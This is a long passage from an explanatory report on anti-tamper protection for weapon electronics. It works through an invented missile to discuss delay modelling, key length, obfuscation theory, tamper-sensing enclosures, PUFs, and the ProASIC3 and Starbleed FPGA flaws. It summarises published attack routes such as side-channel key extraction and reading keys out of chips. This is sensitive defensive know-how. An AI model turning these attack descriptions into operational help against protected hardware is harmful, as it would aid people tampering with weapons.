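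The guidebook excludes vulnerabilities, unmodified commercial products, designs, manufacturing details and cryptographic products from CPI. Some of these are not military capabilities, some are not in the weapon, and some would not give an adversary any technology it could use. Other rules may still protect them, for example by classifying a design. The exclusions make sense if the goal is to preserve a technical lead, since a software flaw is not a US advantage, but a flaw may be what an intruder needs.

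The same gap can leave safety functions unprotected. Say the invented missile has a safety interlock that keeps it from arming until it is well clear of the launching aircraft. The interlock uses an ordinary motion sensor and a few lines of code on a commercial processor. Foreign engineers would learn nothing from it, so it isn't CPI and may get no anti-tamper protection, even though someone who changed the code could kill the pilot. It might get some protection if it happens to share a sealed box with the tracking algorithm.

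The department's 2012 acquisition guidebook, which Donatelli reproduces, let a program manager designate a commercial part as CPI if it performed a critical function and the risk of manipulation needed mitigation. The 2022 guidebook excludes unmodified commercial technology from CPI, without that exception.

Cybersecurity rules are meant to cover these gaps. A program has to consider these rules whether or not it has any CPI. The Department of the Air Force version requires engineers to identify every connection between a weapon and its supporting equipment, including equipment for testing, maintenance and training, and to assess each connection for weaknesses. They also have to check the software for vulnerabilities throughout the weapon's life and design the system to keep its most important functions working under attack. Cybersecurity testing assesses how well the resulting weapons resist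 intruders.

A separate analysis identifies mission-critical functions and the components, however ordinary, that perform them. It rates each by the effect of its failure, from Level I (total mission failure) to Level IV (little or no effect). The main concern is sabotage, such as malicious code inserted during manufacturing. Woods advises engineers to draw on existing studies of safety-critical functions, so this analysis could well include the interlock.

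But the levels measure harm to the mission, which is not the same as safety. If the interlock never lets the missile arm, the mission fails completely, which is Level I. If it lets the missile arm too early, the missile may still hit its target, so a literal reading of the scale could put that failure at Level IV. The interlock would probably still get a high rating because it could keep the missile from arming. Engineers who considered only that failure might then add a backup way to arm the missile, which would make early arming more likely.

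## Setting how long the protection must last

Once a program has identified what to protect, its engineers have to decide how long the protection must last. Huber and Scott agree with GAO that no technique is foolproof. But military technology loses value with age, so protection succeeds if exploiting the technology takes longer than the technology stays valuable.

Suppose the tracking algorithm in the hypothetical air-to-air missile would give an advantage for 15 years after the missile enters service if it stayed secret. An enemy recovers a dud in year 3, takes six years to extract and understand the algorithm, and takes one more year to build a better decoy. The decoy appears in year 10, so the protection fell five years short. If the enemy had recovered its first dud in year 12, the same six years of delay would have been enough. Planners can't know when an enemy will first recover a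 missile, so a cautious planner assumes it will happen early.

The advantage a protected technology provides usually fades gradually. *Quantitative Evaluation of Risk for Investment Efficient Strategies in Cybersecurity* (Carin, Cybenko and Hughes, 2007) models the technology's value as declining as other technology advances and the mission becomes less important. If the value declines this way, a break in year 14 does much less harm than one in year 4, so a program can tolerate some risk of a late break.

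### The shortest route sets the delay

An enemy can usually go after the algorithm in several ways. Each route has layers of protection that the enemy must defeat in turn. In a simple model, the time for a route is the sum of the times for its layers, and the time to exploit the system, T, is the smallest of these sums:

T = min(R₁, R₂, R₃, …), where each R = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here R₁ is the total for the first route, and t₁ is the time to defeat the first layer on a route. The following times, in months, are invented:

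| Route to the algorithm | Time for each layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Open the seeker | Housing 2, coating 10, encryption key 18, understanding the program 6 | 36 |
| Read a copy stored in test equipment | Access controls 3, understanding the program 6 | 9 |
| Work out the algorithm from the seeker's behavior | Building a test rig 12, experiments 36 | 48 |

The delay is nine months because the enemy uses the test equipment. If the program pays for a coating and key storage that are each twice as hard to defeat, the first route grows from 36 months to 64, but the delay doesn't change. Huber and Scott compare this to fitting a special lock on the front door while the back gate stays open.

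Removing the copy from the test equipment closes the short route and raises the delay to 36 months. Once the copy is gone, better key storage can increase the delay further. Doubling the 18 months it contributes lengthens the first route to 54 months, but the delay rises only to 48 because the enemy could then succeed sooner by studying the seeker's behavior.

A layer that several routes share is especially useful. If the engineers had left the test equipment alone and made the program take 12 months to understand instead of six, the delay would have risen from nine months to 15.

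The model can overestimate the time needed because it adds up the layers as if the enemy worked on one at a time. A second team could practice on a similar commercial chip while the first is still removing the coating. The model can also underestimate the time, because the enemy doesn't know the routes in advance and may spend a year on one that fails. The times also change as tools improve, and AI may shorten the work of understanding a program more than the work of removing a coating.

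The time a task takes is also different from its difficulty. *Metrics for Evaluating the Barrier and Time to Reverse Engineer a Product* (Harston and Mattson, 2010) gives the example of a computer keyboard, where measuring one key is easy but measuring all of them may take a while. An enemy can speed up that kind of work by hiring more people, but extra people help less with a layer of protection that nobody knows how to defeat.

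### What a year of delay is worth

Engineers can nearly always add more protection if somebody will pay for it. Huber and Scott treat the anti-tamper requirement as a trade-off against cost, schedule and military usefulness. In their example, a program with a $50 million development budget spends $10 million, equal to 20 percent of that budget, on a technique that gives five years of protection. They question whether five years is worth that much. They find the same $10 million more attractive if the program has a larger budget and gets ten years of protection.

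They don't say how large the second budget is. If it were $500 million, the protection would add only 2 percent to it. Whatever the budget, the cost per year of delay falls from $2 million to $1 million.

The cost per year is a more useful comparison than the percentage of the budget, which helps a manager judge whether the program can afford the protection but doesn't measure what the protection is worth. A $50 million program might develop an algorithm that a billion dollars' worth of missiles depends on, and $10 million for five more years of protection would then be cheap.

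Protection also has no value once the advantage it protects is gone. Huber and Scott describe a custom chip whose performance commercial products will match within three to five years. If a program spent $10 million to protect this chip for ten years, it would get at most five useful years, at $2 million each. If commercial products matched the chip in three years, each useful year would cost about $3.3 million. Huber and Scott count these years from when engineers design the chip into the weapon, so if development takes five years, the weapon may enter service with a chip no better than what anyone can buy. They conclude that heavy spending on protecting such a chip may not make much sense.

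### What key length can and cannot buy

Huber and Scott contrast the chip with encrypted software, where a stronger method might multiply the time to break the code by ten and keep the weapon safe for its expected life. They reproduce a table of code-breaking times from a 1997 newspaper article:

| Key length in bits | Time to break |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2 seconds |
| 56 | 35 hours |
| 64 | 1 year |
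| 80 | 70,000 years |
| 112 | 10¹⁴ years |
| 128 | 10¹⁹ years |

A bit is a one or a zero, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the time needed to try them all. Going from 40 bits to 56 doubles the time 16 times, which multiplies it by 65,536. Two seconds becomes 131,072 seconds, or about 36 hours, close to the 35 in the table. Going from 56 bits to 64 multiplies the time by 256, which turns 35 hours into 373 days, or about a year.

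The times are now mostly of historical interest. The first row implies a machine that tries about 550 billion keys a second. A machine a thousand times faster would cut the 80-bit time from 70,000 years to 70, but the 128-bit time would still be 10¹⁶ years. All these figures assume the code-breaker has no better method than trying every key.

An enemy who holds the missile may do better to take the key from the device than to search for it. Copying a 128-bit key out of a chip takes about as long as copying a 40-bit one. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that attackers might recover a key by side-channel analysis, inferring it from physical signs such as the power a chip uses. In the invented missile, searching for the key would take 10¹⁹ years but extracting it from the chip would take 18 months, so doubling the key length would not add to the delay.

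### Whether a program can hide its own workings

The missile has to decrypt its software to run it, and encryption no longer hides the program once it is decrypted. Obfuscation is meant to help by rewriting the program so that it works as before but is harder to understand. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, distinguishes making reverse engineering cumbersome from making it as infeasible as reading well-encrypted text without the key. If engineers could make reverse engineering infeasible for any program, they would have much less need to settle for delaying it.

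In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no general method can turn every program into a "virtual black box". Obfuscated code meets this standard if whatever someone can efficiently learn from it, they could also have learned by feeding inputs to the program and watching the outputs. They proved the result by constructing programs that no obfuscator can protect to this standard.

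In simplified form, such a program contains a secret password and a secret reply, which it returns when given the password. It also accepts other programs as input, runs each of them on the password, and prints its secrets if the correct reply comes back. Someone who can only type inputs would have to guess the password, but anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed the program a copy of itself. The program then prints its secrets because the copy returns the correct reply.

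The proof uses contrived programs and doesn't show that an enemy can reverse-engineer every program. A missile's tracking algorithm may be easier to hide. But engineers can't buy a general tool that is proven to hide any program they put through it. Barak and colleagues extended the result to obfuscators that only approximately preserve what a program does, and constructed encryption and signature schemes that no obfuscator can protect.

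The same researchers proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, and one of them is obfuscated, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which one it was. Garg and colleagues published the first candidate method for general programs in 2013. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Jain, Lin and Sahai later based a method on well-founded mathematical assumptions. Cini, Lai and Woo point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (2025) that this method is not secure against quantum computers, which is a drawback for a weapon meant to stay in service for decades.

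The immediate obstacle to using this kind of obfuscation is the size of the programs it produces. Barak describes an early implementation that turned 16 basic logic gates into 31 gigabytes. More recently, the newsletter article *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reported that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. A missile seeker has to process radar data many times a second on a small computer, so programs this large would be impractical.

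Researchers are trying to reduce this computational overhead. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces one of the most computationally demanding steps with simpler matrix multiplication, but still calls the field "far from practical". *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a goal and puts the project at 10 percent complete. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* expects the overhead to be tolerable for its own purpose, though it does not base this on measurements.

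Even a fast version of this method might not hide a particular tracking algorithm very well, although it would do so about as well as any method could. The obfuscated software would also still work, so an enemy could put it in its own missile without understanding it, or test it on thousands of simulated decoys to find one that it misses.

### Buying a delay that is hard to measure

There is a good case that delay is the only goal an anti-tamper program can honestly set. Neither engineering nor theory can guarantee prevention, and if a program promised it, commanders might rely on a secret that an enemy had already learned. Aiming for delay also lets planners schedule replacements. If they expect an algorithm to stay secret for six years after capture, they can plan to replace it in five.

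The figure of six is hard to determine. GAO's 2008 audit found that four of five programs with experience of the question had difficulty telling how much protection was enough. One program office had trouble choosing between competing contractors because it didn't know how to determine the level of protection it needed. A contractor that promises ten years of delay can't easily prove it will deliver them, and the buyer may have to wait ten years to find out.

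The Defense Department was slow to produce tools for deciding how much protection a program needed. In 2004, the Air Force Research Laboratory was still developing a system for rating the value of different anti-tamper techniques. The Missile Defense Agency later built a model to help managers make the decision, but the executive agent and the military services found it too long and complex. The department told GAO that it was drafting classified guidelines to give programs a rough idea of the protection required. Outsiders can't tell whether the protection levels now in use correspond to a number of years.

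In *Cybersecurity Strategies*, Carin, Cybenko and Hughes (2008) tried to measure how long it takes to break a system's protection. Hughes ran a technology office at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The three argue that hiring a team to attack a protected system is expensive and usually produces a single sample, the time that one team took using one approach. To estimate the whole range of likely times, they modeled an attack as a series of steps and had specialists examine the protected software and bet real money on the chances and costs of each step. A separate team then carried out an attack, which settled the bets.

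The example is small, with software worth $30,000 and attackers who cost $60 an hour. The best strategy for attackers who had to discover the protections by trial and error was to give up after about 151 hours without success, which gave them roughly a 25 percent chance of breaking in.

When the researchers assumed that the attackers already knew the best way to attack, the protection lasted about one hundredth as long. Three layers then held for 5.4 hours on average and never more than about 14.5. Adding a fourth cut the attackers' chance of success to 35 percent and their expected gain from $29,674 to $9,921, so the extra layer preserved $19,753 of value. (The article misprints the difference as $19,953.) The 35 percent partly reflects a limitation of the calculation, which gave the attackers no more computing capacity against four layers than against three.

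These numbers can't be applied directly to a missile. A government laboratory would not stop after 151 hours, and specialists who bet on a familiar kind of software protection may be much worse at guessing how a foreign laboratory would approach an unfamiliar chip. The factor of 100 is still a warning about how much an estimate can depend on what the enemy knows. Huber and Scott call many anti-tamper techniques "fragile" because knowing how a program has applied one greatly helps an enemy defeat it. If the same factor held for a weapon, ten years of protection would shrink to about five weeks once the enemy had stolen the anti-tamper plan and worked out the best attack from it.

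## Choosing protections for hardware

Once a program has decided what to protect and for how long, its engineers choose the measures. In the invented missile, an enemy who opened the seeker had to get past a housing, a coating and a stored key before starting to understand the tracking algorithm. The protections in real weapons are secret, and *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) notes that commercial manufacturers say little about theirs either. Most public evidence therefore comes from bank payment terminals, the modules that store companies' encryption keys, and chips that researchers can buy and attack in a laboratory.

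### Coatings

An ordinary chip has a thin surface layer that keeps out moisture and dirt. An anti-tamper coating is opaque and much harder to remove without wrecking the part. Engineers can coat a single chip or cover a whole circuit board in epoxy, a hard resin that also hides the wiring.

A coating needs no power and can't raise a false alarm. Its main drawbacks are heat and repair. Epoxy conducts heat poorly, so a fast processor may need a metal path for cooling or may have to run more slowly. Epoxy also expands at a different rate from the components as the temperature changes, which can crack their joints. The coating obstructs depot technicians as well as an enemy, so the depot may have to replace a whole board when a two-dollar part fails.

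The coating also has to cover every side. Staat and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got around a chip's tamper detection by probing the chip from the back.

### Enclosures and sensors

To detect an attack, which a coating can't do, engineers can wrap the circuit board in a cover containing a mesh of fine conductive tracks. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a review of ways to secure AI chips, describes both methods. If a drill breaks a track, the measurement changes and the device responds, usually by erasing its keys.

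Commercial products vary widely in how much tampering they detect. One Amazon module for storing keys has a hard metal case and a switch that trips when someone removes the cover. IBM's 4767 has a mesh around the electronics, plus voltage and temperature sensors. Making IBM's enclosures takes many delicate steps and intensive quality control, but Staat and colleagues knew of no public case of anyone breaking into a state-of-the-art module of this kind. Researchers have used needles to defeat the tamper protection of two cheaper devices, both payment terminals, and could then extract card details and PINs.

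Sensors for light, vibration, temperature and voltage can detect other kinds of attack. Light inside a sealed box means someone has opened it, and a chip outside its normal temperature or voltage range can make errors that reveal secrets. These sensors are small and cheap, but the conditions a weapon normally endures can cause false alarms. A missile under a fighter's wing can go from a hot runway to extreme cold in minutes, vibrating throughout. If engineers set the alarm limits wide enough for normal flight, an attacker in a laboratory can do more without triggering an alarm.

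A mesh also makes repair harder, because a technician cannot open it and seal it again. A closed cover traps heat as well.

### A public scale of protection

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, is a public example of graded requirements. NIST is the US standards agency, and accredited laboratories test encryption products against its four levels. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a chip maker's guide to the standard, summarizes the physical requirements:

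| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with an ordinary protective layer |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and materials that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings and erases unprotected secrets if someone tampers with a cover or door; protection against abnormal operating conditions, or rigorous testing under them |
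| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately caused faults |

Level 3 requires detection only at covers and doors, so someone who drilled through a wall of the case might go undetected. Each level adds features, but no level corresponds to a number of months or years of delay. NIST warns that meeting the standard doesn't by itself make a device secure.

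The Defense Department has its own anti-tamper levels, separate from those in FIPS 140-3. FIPS 140-3 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, not a foreign weapons laboratory. Equipment for classified information can go through a different approval process. Because the Defense Department's levels are not public, outsiders can't tell how a FIPS Level 4 enclosure would rate on them.

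### Enclosures with and without batteries

A mesh detects tampering only while a circuit is measuring it, but a missile spends most of its life switched off in storage. The usual solution is a battery that powers both the circuit and a small memory, which holds the keys and loses its contents when the power stops. The circuit can erase the keys almost instantly, and they are also lost if an enemy waits for the battery to run down.

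Batteries let these products respond immediately, according to a survey by Obermaier and Immler (2018), *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*. But a battery adds weight, makes the device less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. The monitor also has to run on very little power, which limits how sensitive its measurements can be. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* adds that manufacturers need specialized equipment to make the enclosures. By 2019 manufacturers had discontinued some of the existing products, according to the abstract of a talk published by CCC (2019), a German hackers' association.

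Obermaier and Immler prefer enclosures based on a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from small, unavoidable manufacturing differences. For example, when a memory chip powers on, each cell settles at one or zero depending on tiny differences between its transistors, and the same chip produces nearly the same pattern every time. A device can correct the few errors and turn the pattern into a key. It doesn't have to store the key, because it can measure the pattern again each time it starts.

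An enclosure around a circuit board can supply the key that decrypts the device's software. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes a foil with two layers of electrodes that engineers wrap around the board. At start-up, the device measures the capacitance between the layers and derives the key from it. If someone has drilled through the foil, the measurements differ, the device derives the wrong key and the software stays encrypted.

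An enemy can work on such an enclosure undisturbed while the power is off, but will find no key inside. Once the device starts, the key is in its memory, so the device still needs live monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using the same enclosure first to produce the key and then to detect tampering while the device runs.

The design depends on the enclosure's measurements staying the same after years of aging, heat and vibration. Engineers can make the error correction tolerate more change from aging, but it may then also tolerate more damage from an attacker. If the correction is too strict, an undamaged missile may fail to decrypt its software when someone tries to use it.

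Obermaier and Immler prefer battery-free enclosures, but they had helped develop one, and their paper is a position paper rather than a neutral test. Their argument is strongest for equipment that sits in storage, such as missiles. A ground radar that is almost always on would benefit less, since its battery only has to cover short power interruptions.

### Monitoring a whole case by radio

Meshes suit something the size of a circuit board, but wrapping a whole computer in one is difficult. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves traveled between them. An object that enters the case changes how the waves reflect. The system records a reference measurement in a safe place, compares later measurements with it, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

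The researchers tested the system by having a robot lower metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system reliably detected needles a tenth of a millimeter thick once they were 16 millimeters deep. The researchers then tested it in a working server, with fans turning and the processor's temperature varying by more than 20°C. Needles fit through 170 of the holes in the server's lid, but the main test used only the 117 in the area that the antennas covered well. For ten days the robot inserted needles one millimeter thick to a depth of 40 millimeters while the server alternated between idling and working at full load.

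With a professional measuring instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions without a false alarm. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. These are good results for a first prototype, but the researchers used the test's own data to choose a threshold that gave no false alarms. A fielded device would need its threshold set in advance, without the next ten days of measurements.

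False alarms matter a great deal when the response is to erase the keys. With the professional instrument, the prototype took a quarter of a second per reading and averaged ten readings, so a monitor like it could make a decision every 2.5 seconds. Even if each decision had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the device would wrongly erase its keys about once a month.

The test also used only metal needles and ready-made holes, and the measuring equipment was outside the case. A nonmetallic tool might be harder to detect, while an attacker who had to drill the holes might be easier to detect. Radio monitoring makes repair easier than a mesh does, because a technician can open the case, close it and record a new reference. But it still needs a battery, because the system has to treat any loss of power as possible tampering, since someone could have altered the monitor while it was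 off.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor built in a desktop computer. The new system can switch a panel of 64 small reflectors to change the radio pattern inside the case. One aim was to use less of the radio spectrum, because the original system's very wide band could interfere with other equipment and break radio regulations. With the wide band, the new system detected a needle in all 250 positions tested, but before the researchers tuned the reflectors, it missed 77 percent at one frequency when using a band 350 times narrower.

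They also measured the effect of a single cooling fan on the narrow-band system:

| Conditions | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random reflector settings | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors almost canceled the effect of the fan, but the system still missed more than 20 percent of needles. The reflectors also made it harder for an attacker to hide a needle by transmitting a false signal. If the attacker didn't know the reflectors' settings, the system missed fewer than 10 percent of needles under the best conditions. Neither experiment resembles a missile in flight, so for now the method looks better suited to servers and ground equipment.

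### Keys and programmable chips

Many weapons contain field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration. FPGAs let a weapon maker use its own circuit design without paying a factory for a custom chip. In the most common type, the configuration is stored in a separate memory chip, where anyone with the circuit board can often copy it. FPGA manufacturers therefore let buyers encrypt the configuration, which the FPGA decrypts with a key it stores internally.

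*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes two common places to store that key. Battery-backed memory can erase it quickly, but needs a battery, with the drawbacks that brings. Fuses, tiny links that the chip alters permanently, need no battery, but they still hold the key when an enemy finds the missile. Researchers have read keys out of chips despite these protections.

A PUF inside the chip removes the need to store the key. Ender and colleagues warn that someone who could load an altered configuration onto the chip could make it reveal the PUF's output, so *Exploring Delay-Based PUFs for Energy-Efficient Low-Overhead Security of Wearable Devices* (2026) overstates the protection when it says that attackers cannot identify keys made this way. A PUF only produces a key, so the chip needs other circuits to do the encryption. Because every chip has a different key,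 a depot that replaces a chip has to encrypt the configuration again for the new one.

### The ProASIC3 and the word "backdoor"

Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold the ProASIC3 FPGA for military and industrial use. The chip stores its configuration internally, and the maker said nobody could read it back out. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) found an undocumented function that let anyone with the right key read the configuration, and they extracted the key.

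They reported in a later statement that this took one day, and that the same key worked on all chips in four of the maker's product families. Skorobogatov estimated that the parts needed to extract a different key, the one that encrypts configurations, cost under $100. The expected security of a setting was a poor guide to how long it withstood attack. They broke the permanent lock, rated "ultra high", in minutes, but took days to read the configuration, which they had rated only "high". The function is part of the silicon, so the maker could not remove it from chips already in use.

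*Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces Microsemi's reply. The company said that it disabled this internal test facility in all shipped devices, that only a customer's own passcode could open it, and that the highest security setting blocked it completely. The researchers answered that they could extract the passcode too. According to Computerwoche, Microsemi said it could not confirm the key extraction because it didn't have the researchers' equipment.

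When a draft leaked in May 2012, some headlines blamed China. Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) countered that there was no evidence that China had inserted the function or that anyone had meant harm, since manufacturers often leave debugging features in products by accident. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies ever accusing China and reports that Microsemi later confirmed the function was its factory test interface. But his own letter to government officials probably encouraged the mistake by describing the chip as "manufactured in China" and the backdoor as "inserted by the manufacturer".

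The two researchers call a function a backdoor if it gives access to a customer's design that should be impossible. The ProASIC3 function fits that definition whatever its purpose. Their paper also calls it "deliberately inserted", but that would be true of a test interface too, and they did not establish that anyone intended it for spying. An enemy with a captured chip can use the function whatever the motive behind it. The motive does affect how a weapon program should fix the problem, because looking for saboteurs in the factory won't help if the designers put the function there for testing.

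### Starbleed

Ender and colleagues found a flaw, now known as Starbleed, in Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs, which brought in about 35 percent of the company's revenue at the time. An attacker with access to a chip's configuration port could recover the whole decrypted configuration and make altered configurations that the chip would accept as genuine. Recovering the configuration of one model took 3 hours and 42 minutes and required no sophisticated equipment. Earlier attacks on the series had mostly required expensive instruments, considerable expertise and physical access.

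The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on September 24, 2019. The next day the company confirmed it and said that it could not fix it without changing the silicon. The attack did not work on Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips.

Electronic Design's *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2020) argued that the general press had exaggerated the danger. That is reasonable for many products, because an attacker still has to reach the configuration port. A laboratory with a captured missile can reach it easily. As Ruhr University Bochum (2020) pointed out when it announced the result, an attacker may also be able to reach the port remotely, if another processor in the system is on a network and loads the FPGA's configuration.

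Failures like these can quickly make a delay estimate obsolete. In the invented missile, extracting the key from the chip took 18 of the 36 months on the route through the seeker. If the chip had a flaw like Starbleed, that step would take an afternoon and the whole route about 18 months. The housing and coating would still add their full delay for each new sample. But every missile with that chip would have the same flaw, and the program could remove it only by replacing the chips.

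### Obfuscating the circuit

Ender and colleagues suggest obfuscation as a partial remedy for products that have to keep their flawed chips. Engineers can obfuscate a circuit much as they would a program, for example by adding dummy states to its control logic, so an enemy who has decrypted the configuration still has to work out which parts matter. Some obfuscated circuits also stay locked until they receive the right sequence of inputs.

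Other schemes tie a design to one chip. *PUFBind* (2025) describes encrypting a circuit design with a key from a chip's PUF, so that the design won't run on a copy of the chip. This also stops a dishonest factory from making extra units to sell.

Obfuscation makes the circuit larger, and a larger circuit usually uses more power and gives off more heat. Ender and colleagues cite a benchmark study that considers 5 percent more chip area realistic and 10 percent acceptable for sensitive designs. They add that current methods are "not ideal" and don't estimate how long obfuscation would delay an attacker. A program could reasonably add obfuscation behind encryption, but would have trouble justifying a claim that it adds a specific number of months.

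### What each measure protects

Some of these measures help only against an opponent who has the equipment in hand, while others can also hinder someone who steals a configuration file or reaches the chip through a network.

| Measure | What it protects | Main costs | Useful only against a physically present opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque coating | Layout of a chip or board | Heat, difficult repair | Yes |
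| Battery-backed mesh enclosure | Keys and electronics inside it | Weight, limited storage life, difficult repair | Yes |
| Environmental sensors | Keys and chips under abnormal conditions | False alarms | Mostly, although software can also overheat a chip |
| Radio monitoring | Contents of a whole metal case | Battery, blind spots, false alarms | Yes |
| Enclosure with a PUF | Encrypted software while the power is off | Failure if the enclosure ages too much | Yes |
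| PUF inside a chip | The key while the power is off | Error correction, new encryption after a chip replacement | No, stolen files also won't run on other chips |
| Protected key storage | Keys | A battery, or fuses that keep the key after capture | No, it can also stop hostile software from reading the key |
| Encrypted configuration | The circuit design and, if the chip checks it properly, its integrity | Key management, flaws that nobody can patch | No |
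| Circuit obfuscation | The circuit design after someone decrypts it | Larger circuit, more power and heat | No |

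## Choosing protections for software and firmware

Suppose the export version of the invented missile has a range limit set in its software. A foreign laboratory may want to read that software to learn how the tracking algorithm rejects decoys, while the buyer may only want to remove the limit. The program needs secrecy to keep the laboratory from reading the code, and integrity to keep the buyer from changing it. *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies* (Bryant, Atallah and Stytz, 2004) notes that export software is often a deliberately degraded copy of the full version, and that attackers try to switch the missing features back on.

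Few measures serve both aims equally well:

| Measure | What it does | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Keeps the program scrambled until the device needs it | Yes, while the program is in storage | Only with an added check |
| Obfuscation | Makes the program harder to understand | Partly | Indirectly, because an attacker has to find what to change |
| Self-checking code | Compares the running program with a reference value | No | Detects changes |
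| Secure boot | Starts only software with a valid signature | No | Yes, at start-up |
| Attestation | Sends a signed report of what software the device is running | No | Reports changes but doesn't prevent them |

### Encrypted storage

A missile with encrypted storage keeps only scrambled software in its memory chips. When the missile starts up, its processor gets the key from fuses, battery-backed memory or a PUF, decrypts the software into working memory and runs it.

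Encrypted software must be decrypted before it can run, because a processor can only carry out instructions it recognizes, and an encrypted instruction looks like a random number. Anyone who can read the working memory of a running missile can therefore get the decrypted software without the key.

Bryant and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the encryption wrapper, which decrypts each piece of the program just before it runs. No single snapshot of memory contains the whole program, but a patient attacker can assemble it from many snapshots. They rate wrappers as effective against someone who only studies the stored copy but weak against someone who can run the program. Repeated decryption also slows the program, so designers often use lighter encryption.

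A stronger arrangement decrypts the software inside the processor chip, so the memory chips around it never hold a readable copy. An attacker then has to get inside the processor chip, where the coatings and sensors are. In 2004, Bryant and colleagues thought the time needed for decryption would be a problem for small embedded computers. Many processors now have dedicated encryption circuits, which weakens that objection.

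Encryption alone doesn't protect a program from being altered. With some methods, a change to the encrypted copy causes a predictable change in the decrypted program, even if the attacker can't read the rest of it. Designers therefore add a signature or a similar check to detect changes.

### Obfuscation

An opponent who gets hold of the decrypted program may still face obfuscation, which comes in three main kinds:

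- **Layout.** The obfuscator replaces meaningful names, so "fuel_remaining" becomes "a7".
- **Data.** It changes how the program stores values, for example by splitting the number 300 into 112 and 188.
- **Control.** It reorders the program's steps or adds false branches.

False branches often depend on an opaque predicate, a test whose result the obfuscator knows but a reader has to work out. For example, x(x + 1) is even for any whole number x, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A program can test whether the product is even, do its real work if it is, and hold plausible but meaningless code in the other branch, which never runs. Software tools would solve this example quickly, so real obfuscators use harder ones.

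Bryant and colleagues distinguish how much an obfuscation confuses a person (potency) from how well it resists automatic removal (resilience). They also prefer to obfuscate machine code rather than source text, because a compiler may simplify obfuscated source and undo the protection, or fail to simplify it and produce a slow program.

### How much obfuscation slows people down

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students. In two-hour sessions, the students used a debugger to work on two Java programs, a car racing game and a chat program, each just over a thousand lines long. Each program had two comprehension tasks, such as finding the code that counts laps, and two change tasks, such as giving the car unlimited fuel.

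Three of the experiments compared obfuscated code with clear code:

| Obfuscation and students | Change tasks solved, clear → obfuscated | Average minutes per correct comprehension task | Average minutes per correct change task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 10 master's students | 15 of 18 → 8 of 20 | 7.4 → 19.0 | 11.4 → 14.8 |
| Renaming, 22 PhD students | 33 of 38 → 24 of 40 | 4.8 → 12.5 | 4.5 → 9.9 |
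| Opaque predicates, 16 master's students | 21 of 32 → 22 of 28 | 4.2 → 5.2 | 5.6 → 8.6 |

Renaming made students take about 2.6 times as long to complete comprehension tasks correctly and reduced their success on the change tasks, but it had no clear effect on how many comprehension tasks they got right. Opaque predicates tripled the size of the programs but had little effect except on the time students took to make changes. The times exclude students who failed, so they probably understate the delay.

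The other two experiments compared the two obfuscations directly. In one, 13 bachelor's students made only 2 correct changes in 38 attempts, so skill mattered a great deal.

The fastest attacker matters more than the average one when protecting a weapon, because a foreign laboratory needs to succeed only once. On one question about the chat program, the fastest master's student took 1 minute with clear code and 25 minutes with renamed code. But in the renamed game, at least one PhD student gave the car unlimited fuel in a recorded time of zero minutes.

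Multiplying the six months for understanding the missile's program by 2.6 would be a mistake, because the missile's binary already lacks most of its names. An opponent who captures it starts with something like the renamed version. The students also started with decompiled Java, which is much closer to its original source than decompiled machine code is.

A more recent experiment points the other way on which obfuscation works better. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 undergraduates to predict the output of functions shorter than 15 lines before obfuscation, using only pencil and paper. They had 75 minutes for 12 questions. The students got 40.5 percent right with clear code and 31.1 percent with both renaming and control changes, and obfuscation added about a minute to an average of 140 seconds. Renaming alone cost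 less than 2 percentage points, while control changes alone cost more than 6. (*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) later gave the same tasks to language models.)

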